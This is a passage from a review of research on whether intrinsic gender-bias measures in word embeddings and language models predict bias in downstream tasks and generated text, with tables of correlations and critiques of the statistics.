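| Spanish hate speech, migrants | Negative for precision in some conditions | Positive for recall, but only after changes to the training text |

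For recall, the English hate-speech result combines a positive correlation, found when Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues adjusted the vectors, with a negative one, found when they changed the training text. Even before they made any changes, the direction of bias depended on the embedding algorithm. With fastText, precision was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than against women, and with word2vec it was 4 points lower.

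In the Spanish translation of WEAT, nearly all the nouns for both science and art were grammatically feminine ("ciencia", "geometría", "escultura"). Words with the same grammatical gender have more similar vectors, so the translated test partly measured grammar. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues wrote new lists with balanced grammatical gender, but they had fewer data points for Spanish than for English.

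Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues concluded that WEAT should not be used to measure progress in debiasing. The evidence supports this for the standard word lists, since a researcher could not have known in advance which combination of task, language and algorithm would give a positive correlation. The evidence against representation measures in general is weaker. They considered WinoBias a close match for WEAT because both deal with careers, but WEAT's lists compare concepts such as algebra and poetry, whereas WinoBias tests jobs such as physician and secretary.

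### Using the same words on both sides

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the English experiments with word lists taken from the task data. For WinoBias, they calculated WEAT from its male-majority and female-majority jobs and the pronouns "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they chose words typical of hateful tweets, of other tweets and of each group. They added a comparison of tweets that resembled white and African-American English.

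They made 45 embeddings with different levels of bias and calculated rank correlations between WEAT and the gaps in precision, recall and F1. The table gives the range of these correlations across the three gaps and both embedding algorithms and, for WinoBias, across both sentence types.

| Task measure | WEAT with matched words | WEAT with the original lists |
|---|---|---|
| WinoBias | 0.83 to 0.91 | -0.22 to 0.11 |
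| Hate speech, gender | -0.14 to 0.33 | -0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, race | -0.23 to 0.24 | -0.17 to 0.08 |

On WinoBias, the correlation went from almost none to strong when WEAT used matched words. But Katô and Miyao also used the matched words to choose how to alter the embeddings, so two things changed at once. In the matched experiment, they directly moved words such as "physician" and "he" closer together or further apart. In the other, they moved words related to career, family, maths, science and art. These changes may have had little effect on bias in WinoBias, in which case no measure could have shown a strong correlation. Calculating both versions of WEAT on the same set of embeddings would separate the effect of the words used in WEAT from the effect of how the embeddings were altered.

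The reanalysis also did not reproduce the original study's one fairly consistent positive result. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had found a moderate correlation for coreference with word2vec, but Katô and Miyao, using the same lists and algorithm, found correlations between -0.16 and 0.11. They varied the strength of the two debiasing methods differently, which may be enough to explain the difference in results.

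Despite the strong rank correlation, Katô and Miyao found that an embedding with a matched WEAT score of zero still produced a gap of around 10 F1 points on WinoBias. They therefore advise against using WEAT as a substitute for testing on the task.

Hate speech remained hard to predict even with matched words. Katô and Miyao suggest that this is because a hateful word does not always make a tweet hate speech, so the classifier has to consider the rest of the tweet. WinoBias is much closer to what WEAT measures, since the system has to connect a pronoun with one of two jobs. The choice of score is also part of the problem. If an embedding links one group more closely with hateful words, the classifier will probably flag more tweets about that group, which tends to raise recall and lower precision. These effects can largely cancel in F1.

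### Comparing ready-made models

*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) compared 19 existing models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, without altering their bias. Its tests covered gender, race and religion, but measured toxicity, sentiment and stereotypes rather than occupation bias.

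Cao and colleagues used three "intrinsic" measures, of which only CEAT, a version of WEAT for models whose vectors change with the sentence, was a representation measure. The others were StereoSet and Kurita and colleagues' corrected probability score, which here compares how much mentioning a group raises the probability of words such as "happy". For the "extrinsic" measures, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned models to detect toxic comments and hate speech, and scored text that models wrote from the openings of Wikipedia sentences.

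For each measure, they calculated the variance of the scores across groups and correlated these variances across models. The table gives the gender results.

| Extrinsic measure | CEAT (representation) | Corrected score (probability) |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic comments | -0.12 | 0.26 |
| Detecting hate speech | -0.12 | 0.10 |
| Toxicity of generated text | 0.21 | -0.28 |
| Sentiment of generated text | -0.03 | 0.54 |

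StereoSet correlated negatively with two measures of stereotypes in generated text (-0.32 and -0.21), but neither correlation was significant. The 0.54 for sentiment is the strongest evidence in these gender results that probabilities predict generated text. But only 12 of the 19 models were suitable for generating text, and with 12 models a correlation must reach about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level. The variance also doesn't show the direction of bias, so a model that writes more negatively about women can have the same score as one that writes more negatively about men.

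Cao and colleagues then tried to align the measures by replacing CEAT's pleasant and unpleasant words with toxic and non-toxic ones. For gender, CEAT's correlation with the toxicity of generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91, while its correlation with sentiment fell from -0.03 to -0.46. This suggests that much of the original disagreement came from comparing sentiment with toxicity.

Other adjustments had much smaller effects. When Cao and colleagues restricted the race comparison to groups that both measures covered, StereoSet's correlations rose from -0.08 to 0.19 and from -0.18 to 0.08. Having models continue StereoSet's own sentences, instead of openings from Wikipedia, raised the second correlation from -0.18 to only 0.02. None of these results differed significantly from zero, and with so few models they are consistent with either a moderate relationship or none.

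In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2022) found that representation measures also disagree with each other. They put words into 11 templates, most of them meant to add no meaning, such as "This is the ..." and "The ... is here." For each template, they calculated WEAT-style scores in BERT for 20 random selections of jobs. If the templates had no effect, their scores would rise and fall together across these selections.

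When the score used BERT's vector for the whole sentence, the correlations between templates ranged from -0.57 to 0.78. Only 20 of the 55 pairs of templates had a significant correlation, and three of those were negative. When the score used the vector of the inserted word, 34 pairs had a significant correlation, all of them positive. The vector for the whole sentence evidently contains a lot of information about the template. A score based on that vector might therefore correlate poorly with a task because of the choice of template, regardless of the model's bias.

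Delobelle and colleagues also compared these scores with results on Bias in Bios. The correlations ranged from -0.80 for a WEAT-style score based on the inserted word to 0.47 for Kurita and colleagues' corrected probability score. CrowS-Pairs, another probability measure, had a correlation of -0.35. Delobelle and colleagues expected negative correlations because a higher score on Bias in Bios means more bias. But a higher WEAT-style score normally means more bias too, so the minus signs are hard to interpret. The comparison covers only five models. If each counts as one data point, a correlation needs a magnitude of at least 0.88 to be significant, so even the -0.80 result is not significant.

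### Bias in the vectors and in the final classifier

A fine-tuned model often combines a language model that turns text into vectors with a small classifier that turns the vectors into an answer. Representation measures cover only the language model, so they can miss bias that comes from the classifier.

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa for occupation prediction and coreference on several versions of the training data. For occupation prediction, they used the original biographies and three altered sets. "Scrubbing" removed first names and words such as "she" and "husband". "Subsampling" discarded biographies until each job had equal numbers of men and women, and "oversampling" repeated some biographies to reach the same balance.

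Their main representation measure was compression. They trained a small extra classifier, called a probe, to predict a person's gender from RoBERTa's vectors. They calculated how much the probe's predictions could shorten a coded list of the genders. A compression of 4 means the list takes a quarter of its original length, including the extra length needed because the probe has to learn to predict the genders. More compression means gender is easier to extract from the vectors.

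After measuring bias, the researchers kept RoBERTa fixed and retrained the final classifier on the original, unbalanced biographies. In the table, bias is the correlation across jobs between the gender gap in true positive rates and the share of women.

| Training data for RoBERTa | Compression | Bias before retraining | Bias after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
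| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling greatly reduced the measured bias, but most of it returned when Orgad and colleagues retrained the classifier. Compression scores had already shown that gender was still almost as easy to extract as in the original model. In another test, they left RoBERTa unchanged and trained only the final classifier on subsampled data. The bias was just 0.15, so a classifier trained on balanced data can hide nearly all the bias on this measure even when the vectors stay the same.

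This also affected the correlation between compression and bias in occupation prediction. Orgad and colleagues measured it with R², the share of the variation in one measure that a linear fit on the other explains. For the sum of the gaps in true positive rates, R² was 0.05 before retraining and 0.45 after. CEAT's correlation with bias was much weaker, with an R² of at most 0.08 for every bias score they used on this task.

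In coreference, compression was already closely related to bias before retraining. Its R² with the WinoBias gap in F1 was 0.82 before retraining and 0.71 after. The R² for CEAT fell from 0.25 to almost zero.

The R² of 0.82 comes from repeated training runs on only four versions of the data, which fall into two groups. The two versions with added gender-swapped sentences had compressions of about 1.5 and WinoBias gaps of 2.3 and 2.4 points. The two without them had compressions of about 2 and gaps of 6.6 and 7.3 points. Any two measures that both fall when researchers add gender-swapped sentences would show a high R² here. The result shows that compression detects a successful intervention, but it is weaker evidence that compression can rank models with smaller differences.

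Orgad and Belinkov used the same approach to test the effect of the data set. They compared compression with sufficiency, a bias score that measures whether people with the same predicted job are equally likely to actually have that job, whatever their gender. R² was 0.567 when they calculated compression from the biographies but 0.025 when they calculated it from WinoBias sentences, although the models and the task were the same.

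That is strong evidence that the choice of data matters, but the probe may also have been predicting something different. In the earlier experiments by Orgad and colleagues, the probe for biographies predicted the gender of a real person, while the one for WinoBias predicted the stereotypical gender of a job. A model can contain much more information about one than about the other.

### Disagreement among probability measures

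Researchers have found similar problems when comparing probability measures with each other. These comparisons involve no application or generated text, so any disagreement must come from the test sentences, the scoring or noise.

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, compared the gender sections of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. They corrected or removed faulty sentences and used the same scoring method for both. They then calculated how much each score changed after versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT were debiased with other researchers' methods. The changes in the two scores had a correlation of only 0.13.

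CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet cover different mixes of stereotypes. Roles and behaviours, which include occupations, made up 42.2% of the sentences in CrowS-Pairs but 15.9% in StereoSet, while personality traits made up 9.7% in CrowS-Pairs and 30.3% in StereoSet. When Zakizadeh and Pilehvar gave both collections the same mix of topics, the correlation rose to 0.63. The correlation between the scores themselves rose less, from 0.38 to 0.48. A model can associate women with warmth without associating them as strongly with nursing, so some disagreement is reasonable.

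Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023), in *Comparing Intrinsic Gender Bias Evaluation Measures without using Human Annotated Examples*, tested probability measures on models with a known gender imbalance. They collected sentences whose gendered words were all male or all female, and fine-tuned 11 versions each of BERT and ALBERT on mixtures ranging from entirely female to entirely male in steps of 10 percentage points. They considered a measure good if it ranked the versions in order of their share of male sentences.

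The study compared five measures, once with news and once with books. AULA, which scores complete sentences without hiding any words, had the highest correlations, from 0.34 to 0.60. Kurita and colleagues' template score had the lowest, from 0.09 to 0.25. With 11 versions, a correlation must reach about 0.60 to be significant, so only AULA's best result was near that level.

Kaneko and colleagues conclude from a low correlation that the template score is inaccurate, but the low correlation may instead mean that the score's correction worked. Their fine-tuning mainly changed the models' general preference for male or female words, which the score corrects for. The fine-tuned models' uncorrected probabilities did follow the training data. For occupations without a strong stereotype, "he" and "she" each had a probability of almost 50% after training on equal numbers of male and female sentences,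 and "he" became much more likely when all the training sentences were male.

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs may have a similar problem. A model that assigns "he" a higher probability than "she" everywhere will favor the stereotyped sentence in some pairs and the anti-stereotyped sentence in others, depending on which gender the stereotype concerns. Kaneko and colleagues changed the models' skew and then judged measures designed mainly to detect stereotypes.

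### How much of the disagreement comes from mismatched data

For coreference, mismatched words could explain most of the disagreement. Katô and Miyao's correlations of 0.83 to 0.91 mean that the matched WEAT scores account for roughly 70 to 80% of the variation in the embeddings' ranks on WinoBias. This is probably an upper estimate, because they used the same words to choose the changes to the embeddings. The original word lists showed almost no relationship, so a researcher using only those lists could easily have concluded that embeddings and coreference bias were unrelated.

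Matching explains much less for hate speech, where the correlations remained small even though both measures used words from the same tweets. In occupation prediction, the final classifier caused part of the disagreement between the measures, and that part remained when both used the same biographies. A representation measure seems most useful when the task depends directly on the association it measures and the final classifier has not been trained to keep that association out of its predictions.

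Noise in the scores accounts for another part, but its size is hard to estimate for the ready-made models because the studies included only 5 to 19 of them.

None of these studies tested whether the probability of "she" after a job title predicts how often a model writes about a woman in that job. Cao and colleagues came closest by comparing probabilities with generated text, but they used different prompts for the two and did not score occupations. Che and colleagues found near-perfect correlations on identical prompts, which fits the idea that mismatched tests cause much of the disagreement.

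The strongest correlations also come from versions of one system whose gender bias researchers had deliberately changed. Models from different developers differ in training data, size and fine-tuning as well, and each of these can affect one measure more than the other. A matched WEAT score may therefore rank such models less reliably than it ranked Katô and Miyao's 45 embeddings.

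## Short benchmarks compared with stories, personas and exercises

Lum and colleagues used chat models to compare short, artificial tests directly with evaluations based on realistic use and tangible effects (RUTEd), a comparison missing from the studies of embeddings and fine-tuned models. They call the short tests "trick tests". They asked whether a developer who picks the least biased model on a short test also gets the model that writes the least biased texts.

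### How the comparison worked

The short test used the fragment "[occupation] is", adapted from BIG-bench, a large collection of language model tests. Lum and colleagues replaced the original jobs with the 40 from WinoBias and calculated neutrality, skew and stereotype scores from the probabilities of male and female words. The separate stereotype test with WinoBias sentences, described earlier, appears only in their 2024 preprint, which covered seven models. The version published in 2025 takes all three scores from the same fragment.

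For the generation measures, they chose three uses they had seen discussed in the media or promoted by AI companies. One was writing user personas, which are invented customers that product designers keep in mind.

| Task | Request, with nurse as the example | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Bedtime story | A bedtime story about a child who grows up to be a nurse, beginning "Once upon a time" | 1,000 tokens |
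| User persona | A short persona for a nurse "using an LLM-based product", with name, age, gender, hobbies, education, likes and dislikes | 150 tokens |
| English exercise | A very short paragraph for an English learner about a nurse, with simple sentences, a name and many third-person singular pronouns | 100 tokens |

The study covered nine models: three sizes of Llama-2, four sizes of Flan-PaLM, GPT-4 and Mixtral. With 30 texts per job and task, or 64 for Flan-PaLM, the total was nearly 49,000 texts. Only the Llama-2 and Flan-PaLM models had usable probabilities, so the comparison with the short test covers only those seven.

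Sample texts about an auditor show how much the task can affect the character's gender, though there are only nine of them. All three Llama-2 models wrote their bedtime story about a boy and their English exercise about a woman, while the personas were one man and two women. One persona holds a "Master of Laws (LLM)", so the model may have taken "LLM-based product" to refer to a law degree.

### Correlations across models

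The table gives the rank correlations between the short test and each writing task across the seven models.

| Writing task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | -0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User personas | -0.25 | 0.54 | -0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | -0.39 | 0.54 |

The mean is 0.12, and every row and column contains at least one negative value. None of the nine correlations reaches the 0.79 needed for significance with seven models.

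Lum and colleagues also checked how often the least biased model on the short test was also the least biased in the writing tasks. Among the three Llama-2 models, the 13-billion-parameter version was least biased on all three scores in the short test. It was also least biased in three of the nine combinations of writing task and score, the same rate as expected by chance. Among all seven models, the least biased model on the short test was never the least biased in the writing tasks, whereas a random choice would be right about one time in seven.

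These counts are weak evidence. If the nine combinations were independent, a random choice would miss all nine about a quarter of the time, and a short test that picked the right Llama-2 model half the time would get three or fewer right about as often.

A model's results on one writing task did not predict its results on another either. Averaged over the three scores, the rank correlation was 0.04 between stories and personas, 0.06 between stories and exercises, and 0.18 between personas and exercises. These figures include GPT-4 and Mixtral. The short test therefore predicted results on a writing task about as well as another writing task did, so it is hard to blame the poor correlations on the short test alone. This supports Lum and colleagues' advice to test a model on the task it will be used for.

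### What seven models can and cannot rule out

With so few models, each of the nine results is compatible with no relationship or a moderate one of about 0.5. Together, they count against the relationship being strong in every case. If the true correlation were 0.8, a result as low as -0.39 would occur well under 1% of the time.

The data support Lum and colleagues' cautious conclusion that there is "not yet evidence" to justify using standard benchmarks as reliable proxies for real-world bias. Their claim that the benchmarks "do not predict" the results of the writing tasks is too strong.

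When choosing the "least biased" model, Lum and colleagues take the one with the lowest skew or stereotype score, even if that score is negative. A model that wrote only about women would have a skew of -1 and would be chosen over a perfectly balanced model with a skew of zero. This problem affects the counts of correct choices but not the rank correlations, which for skew measure whether two tests agree on which models lean more towards men.

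The fragment "accountant is" is also a strange input for these models. Lum and colleagues chose chat and instruction-tuned versions because consumers use them. Such models are trained to respond to requests, which suits bedtime stories, but the fragment is not a request. A fairer short test might have used a complete question, or a sentence that leads naturally to a pronoun. A low correlation could therefore mean that this fragment is a poor probability measure and that a better one would work.

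The unequal sample sizes also distort the neutrality column, by up to 0.05 in favour of the Flan-PaLM models. Lum and colleagues allow for the inflation of absolute gaps when they calculate error bars, but they do not subtract it from the scores. But the effect is too small to explain the overall result. It can change the order only of models that have similar scores and come from different families, and it does not affect skew or stereotype, whose correlations are also inconsistent.

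The rule for deciding gender may matter more for personas, because the prompt asks for the person's gender and a model may answer with a list that includes "Gender: Male". Lum and colleagues counted only pronouns, so they would drop such a persona if the text reached the 150-token limit before a pronoun appeared.

### Agreement on the order of occupations

Lum and colleagues also compared the two measures across the 40 jobs within each Llama-2 model. They describe the correlations as mostly close to zero, but the skew figures in their appendix are higher than this description suggests. They calculated these figures once with the original prompts and once with the average of ten wordings of each prompt.

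| Model | Stories: original / ten wordings | Personas: original / ten wordings | Exercises: original / ten wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.44 / 0.51 | 0.41 / 0.43 | 0.68 / 0.66 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.29 / 0.34 | 0.28 / 0.45 | 0.50 / 0.57 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.29 / 0.39 | 0.05 / 0.33 | 0.32 / 0.46 |

With ten wordings, all nine correlations are positive and above the 0.31 needed for significance with 40 jobs. Their mean is 0.46, compared with 0.36 for the original prompts.

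A correlation of 0.46 is still moderate for this list, which contains only jobs with a clear male or female majority. If both measures placed all 20 male-majority jobs above all 20 female-majority ones but otherwise ordered them at random, the correlation would be about 0.75. Construction worker and carpenter were among the most male jobs on both measures, and housekeeper and receptionist were among the most female. Relative to the other jobs, the most female jobs scored as more female on the short test than in the generated texts, and lawyer and baker scored as more male.

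The stereotype correlations are larger but have different signs. With ten wordings, they range from 0.67 to 0.89 for personas and exercises, and from -0.65 to -0.20 for bedtime stories. An invented example shows how a negative value can arise even if both measures put the jobs in the same order:

| | Short test: male share | Short test: stereotype score | Stories: male share | Stories: stereotype score |
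|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | 90% | 0.8 | 40% | -0.2 |
| Nurse | 60% | -0.2 | 10% | 0.8 |

Both measures show carpenter as the more male job. But the short test leans male and the stories lean female, which reverses the order of the stereotype scores. Something similar may have happened with the Llama-2 models, whose skew correlations for bedtime stories were positive while their stereotype correlations were negative. If so, the short test and the stories ordered the jobs in partly similar ways but differed in their overall lean toward male or female.

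Neutrality gave the weakest results, from -0.34 to 0.38 with ten wordings. It discards the direction of the gap, so a job that is 80% male on one measure and 80% female on the other counts as perfect agreement.

The appendix also pairs the original prompt on one side with the ten-wording average on the other. Many of these correlations are near zero or negative, which helps explain the paper's summary, but some are hard to reconcile with the other results. For the personas of Llama-2 13B, the stereotype correlation is 0.89 when both sides use the ten-wording average, but 0.16 and 0.01 in the two mixed pairings. These three values are possible only if the original persona prompt correlates at no more than about 0.6 with an average that includes it. That would be surprising, because Lum and colleagues found that wording mattered less for the writing tasks than for the short test. The mixed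 pairings need checking before anyone relies on them.

### Repetitive output and other limits

Thirty nearly identical stories from a model provide much less information than 30 distinct ones. To check for this repetition, Lum and colleagues took the 10,800 texts by the Llama-2 models and used sentence vectors to find the groups of 30 whose texts were most alike. They read those groups and a random sample of others, and found varied texts even in the most similar groups. Near-copies are therefore unlikely to explain the results, but a narrower kind of repetition is still possible, since 30 quite different stories about a nurse can all have a girl as the main character.

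Testing different wordings, such as "[occupation] is for", is the more important check. The short test is so sensitive to wording that a developer who relies on one template may get a result that depends as much on the template as on the model. But Lum and colleagues varied the wording only for the three Llama-2 models, so their results don't show whether averaging ten templates would rank all seven models better.

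The study acknowledges that its tasks fall short of real use. Its prompts do not come from records of what people actually ask, and it did not measure effects on readers. It also advises teachers not to choose a model on the basis of these exercises alone. The study covers two genders and one short test, and it avoided alternatives such as StereoSet because turning StereoSet's items into longer tasks would have required more changes.

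### Four formats, four models

The format of a test may matter more than its length if results from the writing tasks differ from each other as much as they differ from those of the short test. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Döll, Döhring and Müller, 2024) compared four short formats on GPT-4, GPT-4o, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The researchers used 45 jobs and wrote 20 new sentences so that the models could not have seen the test during training.

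In the first format, the model filled in a missing pronoun. In the second, it chose the more likely of two sentences that differed only in the pronoun, such as "The cashier received compliments for his friendly demeanor" and the same sentence with "her". In the third, it continued a sentence that was cut off just before the pronoun. In the fourth, it listed ten first names for a person in the job. The instructions for the first three formats ruled out "they".

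Döll and colleagues fitted a straight line to each set of results, with the share of women in the US workforce as the predictor. A line with a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 would match the workforce exactly. For GPT-4 filling in a missing pronoun, the slope was 0.740 and the intercept -0.166. The line therefore predicts a female share of 0.740 × 0.5 - 0.166, or about 20%, for a job with equal numbers of men and women. The table gives the same calculation for every model and format.

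| Model | Missing pronoun | Choice of two sentences | Sentence completion | List of names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20% | 77% | 25% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 85% | 40% | 37% |
| PaLM 2 | 40% | 76% | 43% | 43% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 29% | 70% | 35% | 46% |

Changing the format moves the same model's prediction by 36 to 57 percentage points, compared with 9 to 20 points for changing the model within the same format. Döll and colleagues also conclude that the format had more effect than the model. Someone who used only the two-sentence choice would report that all four models lean towards women, but would report the opposite if they used only the missing pronoun.

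All 16 slopes were positive, however, so jobs with more women in the workforce tended to get more female answers in every format. The slopes ranged from 0.33 to 0.49 for the two-sentence choice and from 0.69 to 0.90 for sentence completion, so the formats differed in how sharply they separated the jobs as well as in the overall balance between male and female answers. This resembles the Llama-2 results, where the ordering of jobs carried over better than the overall balance between men and women.

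None of the four formats measures probabilities. Döll and colleagues collected answers at a temperature close to zero, which exaggerates slight preferences. Their 100 answers per job and format came from 20 sentences asked five times each, so they contain much less information than 100 independent answers would. The list of names also lets a model balance women and men within one answer, which a single pronoun does not. When asked about a cashier, one model alternated women's and men's names at the start of its list.

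### Newer models

Later studies cover more recent models, but none discussed here repeats Lum and colleagues' comparison exactly. Most use a question or a forced choice instead of next-word probabilities.

The closest study is *Beyond Surface Cues* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 models on 18 jobs in English, French and Chinese, with about 50 outputs for each combination. In the short task, the model completed "[occupation] is" with one word from a list of gendered labels. The long tasks were stories and news reports, scored with formulas adapted from Lum and colleagues.

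In English, the stereotype score was 0.5 to 0.8 on the short task, 0.1 to 0.4 for stories, and close to zero for news reports. But the share of news reports about women exceeded the share about men by more than 60 percentage points. A model that makes nearly everyone a woman cannot follow stereotypes closely, because ten of the 18 jobs are stereotypically male. French stories leaned towards men by more than 40 points, while the short task and the news reports leaned towards women. In Chinese, the results for the three tasks largely overlapped.

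Feng and colleagues then estimated how much each factor contributed, using partial omega squared, which is the share of variation a factor explains after the others are taken into account. For the balance between men and women, it was 0.495 for the combination of language and task and 0.106 for the choice of model. If models differ this little compared with tasks, even a little noise can change their ranking. Feng and colleagues do not report whether the models that were most biased on the short task were also the most biased in stories, which was Lum and colleagues' main question.

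Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.1, on 12 jobs and 10 household tasks. They asked each model who usually does the work in the United States, India, Kenya or Nigeria. Separately, without mentioning gender, they asked for scripts and other media featuring a person doing it. The average male share was 44% in the direct answers and 66% in the generated media. For cooks, it was 16% in the direct answers and 79% in the generated media.

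On a scale from -2 (male) to 2 (female), the change in format moved the average 0.72 points towards men, more than the difference between any two models. Six of the eight models moved significantly towards men, by 0.52 to 1.09 points, while UlizaLlama3, a Swahili model trained on conversations mostly with pregnant women and new mothers, moved 0.26 points towards women. Because the shifts were so uneven, the ranking of the models may depend on the format.

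Part of the gap comes from differences in what was asked. A model can correctly answer that most cooks in a country are women and still write a film about a male cook. The scoring also differed. Direct answers could fall on five points of the scale, but generated media could fall on only three. When Kazemi and colleagues reduced the direct answers to three points, about three quarters of the shift remained. Outside the United States, the shift was small and not significant with English prompts. It was largest in Hindi and Yoruba, so an English-only test would have missed most of it.

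Two studies that looked more directly at how models rank both used BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about two people from different social groups. In one item, a man and a woman both leave graduate school. *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (Jin, Kang and colleagues, 2025) turned such items into story openings. In the opening based on this item, "one" of the two plans to marry and adopt children and "the other" has a new job opportunity, and the model's continuation may reveal which is the woman. Across ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, bias in the multiple-choice answers did not predict bias in the stories. The slope was 0.015 in English (p = 0.83) and -0.10 in Korean (p = 0.048).

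These results cover age, religion, disability and other traits as well as gender. The English story scores were close together, between 0.10 and 0.18, and some models varied by several hundredths from one run to the next, so a correlation would have been hard to detect even with a good predictor. The negative Korean slope is harder to explain by noise, although it is only just significant.

*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* compared three small models on gender questions from BBQ in multiple-choice, rating-scale and open-ended formats. The models' ranking sometimes reversed between formats. One item describes a girl who finds maths too easy and a boy who is afraid of failing it, and asks who is bad at maths. In multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B picked the girl and Gemma-3-12B picked "undetermined". In the open-ended format, Llama answered that neither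 was, and Gemma gave the correct answer, the boy.

Short tests can disagree for similar reasons. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) had models answer the same benchmark items in two ways, by judging one option at a time and by choosing between two. Their bias score runs from -1 to 1, where zero means no preference. On gender items from RedditBias, ten models scored within 0.16 of zero when they judged options one at a time, but between 0.51 and 0.82 when they had to choose. The gap largely disappeared when the text contained enough information to settle the answer. Feng and colleagues' short task forces a choice after "[Occupation] is", which contains no such information, so it may produce a much higher bias score than a test without a direct comparison.

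A prompt can also affect the result by looking like a test. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, asked six open models about people with physical traits such as long hair or a moustache. Adding explicit instructions or the phrase "gendered pronoun" made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. The study did not test jobs, but the same effect could make a model look more neutral on a short occupation test than in a bedtime story, where the prompt gives no sign that gender is being measured.

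## Comparisons on identical prompts within one model

In most comparisons so far, researchers used one prompt for the probabilities or internal vectors and another for the generated text, so the difference in prompts could have caused the disagreement. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) similarly attributes some of the conflicting findings on intrinsic and extrinsic bias to mismatched metrics. Several recent studies take both measurements from the same or nearly the same prompt and compare them within a single model.

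These studies usually correlate the measurements across occupations. They can show whether the jobs a model links most closely with women internally are also those for which it most often writes about women. They can't answer Lum and colleagues' question of whether a developer could use one measure to pick the model that is less biased on the other.

### Hidden states and text from the same sentence

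*Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias* (Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues, 2026) tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts were neutral openings such as "My friend is a nurse", which combined 14 professions with six ways of referring to the person, including "someone I know" and "this person". Each model wrote ten continuations of each prompt at a temperature of 0.7, or 60 texts per profession.

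A larger Llama model labelled each text female, male or neutral. Its instructions were to rely on explicit signs such as "she" or "father" and to ignore names and stereotypes. The bias score for a profession $e$ is the share of female texts minus the share of male ones:

$$\text{bias}(e)=\frac{n_F-n_M}{n_F+n_M+n_N}$$

Here $n_F$, $n_M$ and $n_N$ are the numbers of female, male and neutral texts. A positive score means there are more female texts than male ones, which is the opposite sign convention from Lum and colleagues' skew. The polarization score combines the scores of all the professions into one number. It is near zero if the texts favour neither gender for any profession, and high if they strongly favour women for some professions and men for others.

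The internal measure uses hidden states, the vectors that each layer of a model computes while it processes a text. To find out how a layer represents gender, Bouchouchi and colleagues took $K$ pairs of contrasting female and male inputs, subtracted the male hidden state from the female one in each pair, and averaged the differences:

$$\bar\Delta=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(h(x_F^{(k)})-h(x_M^{(k)})\right) \qquad v=\frac{\hat\Sigma^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert\hat\Sigma^{-1}\bar\Delta\rVert}$$

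The result, $v$, is the gender direction for that layer. The matrix $\hat\Sigma$ describes how much the differences vary from pair to pair, and multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to the parts of the vector where they vary a lot. The division gives $v$ length 1.

The latent score of a profession measures how far its hidden states lie along this direction. In its simplest form, a score of this kind is a dot product:

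$$s(e)=\bar h(e)\cdot v$$

Here $\bar h(e)$ is the average hidden state for the prompts about profession $e$. A positive score means the prompts lie on the female side. At layer 20 of the Llama model, nurse and librarian had high positive scores, while electrician and programmer had negative ones.

The generated texts showed similar contrasts, with almost all female for nurse and secretary and consistently male for electrician and butcher. Across the professions, the rank correlation between latent scores and bias scores was high from the earliest layers. Bouchouchi and colleagues contrast this with the weak correlations in earlier studies of embeddings and fine-tuned models.

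They ran the same test on sports, which also have gender stereotypes, and on months, colours, diseases and languages, which mostly don't. For example, a prompt might state that someone has diabetes. For these neutral topics, the correlation was close to zero at every layer, so the method probably doesn't produce a correlation from just any list of words. But gender varied little within these topics, so the correlation would probably have been low even if the two measures were closely connected.

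With 14 professions, a rank correlation must reach about 0.54 to be significant. As with Lum and colleagues' 40 jobs, separating the "female" jobs from the "male" ones could alone produce a high value. The result is therefore stronger evidence that hidden states separate these two groups than that they predict finer differences, such as whether a model writes about more female nurses or more female librarians.

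The result doesn't contradict the earlier null findings, because neither study compared professions within one model. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared versions of an embedding, and Cao and colleagues compared models.

### Removing the gender direction

A correlation can't show whether a model uses the gender direction when it writes. The word "nurse" might affect the hidden states and the choice of pronoun through separate routes. Bouchouchi and colleagues therefore removed the direction from Llama's hidden states while it was generating text. The operation subtracts the part of each hidden state that lies along $v$:

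$$h' = h-(h\cdot v)\,v$$

Afterwards, $h'$ has no component in that direction, and the rest of the vector is unchanged. The polarization score for professions fell from 0.44 to 0.08. This supports a causal link, because changing the internal representation changed the text.

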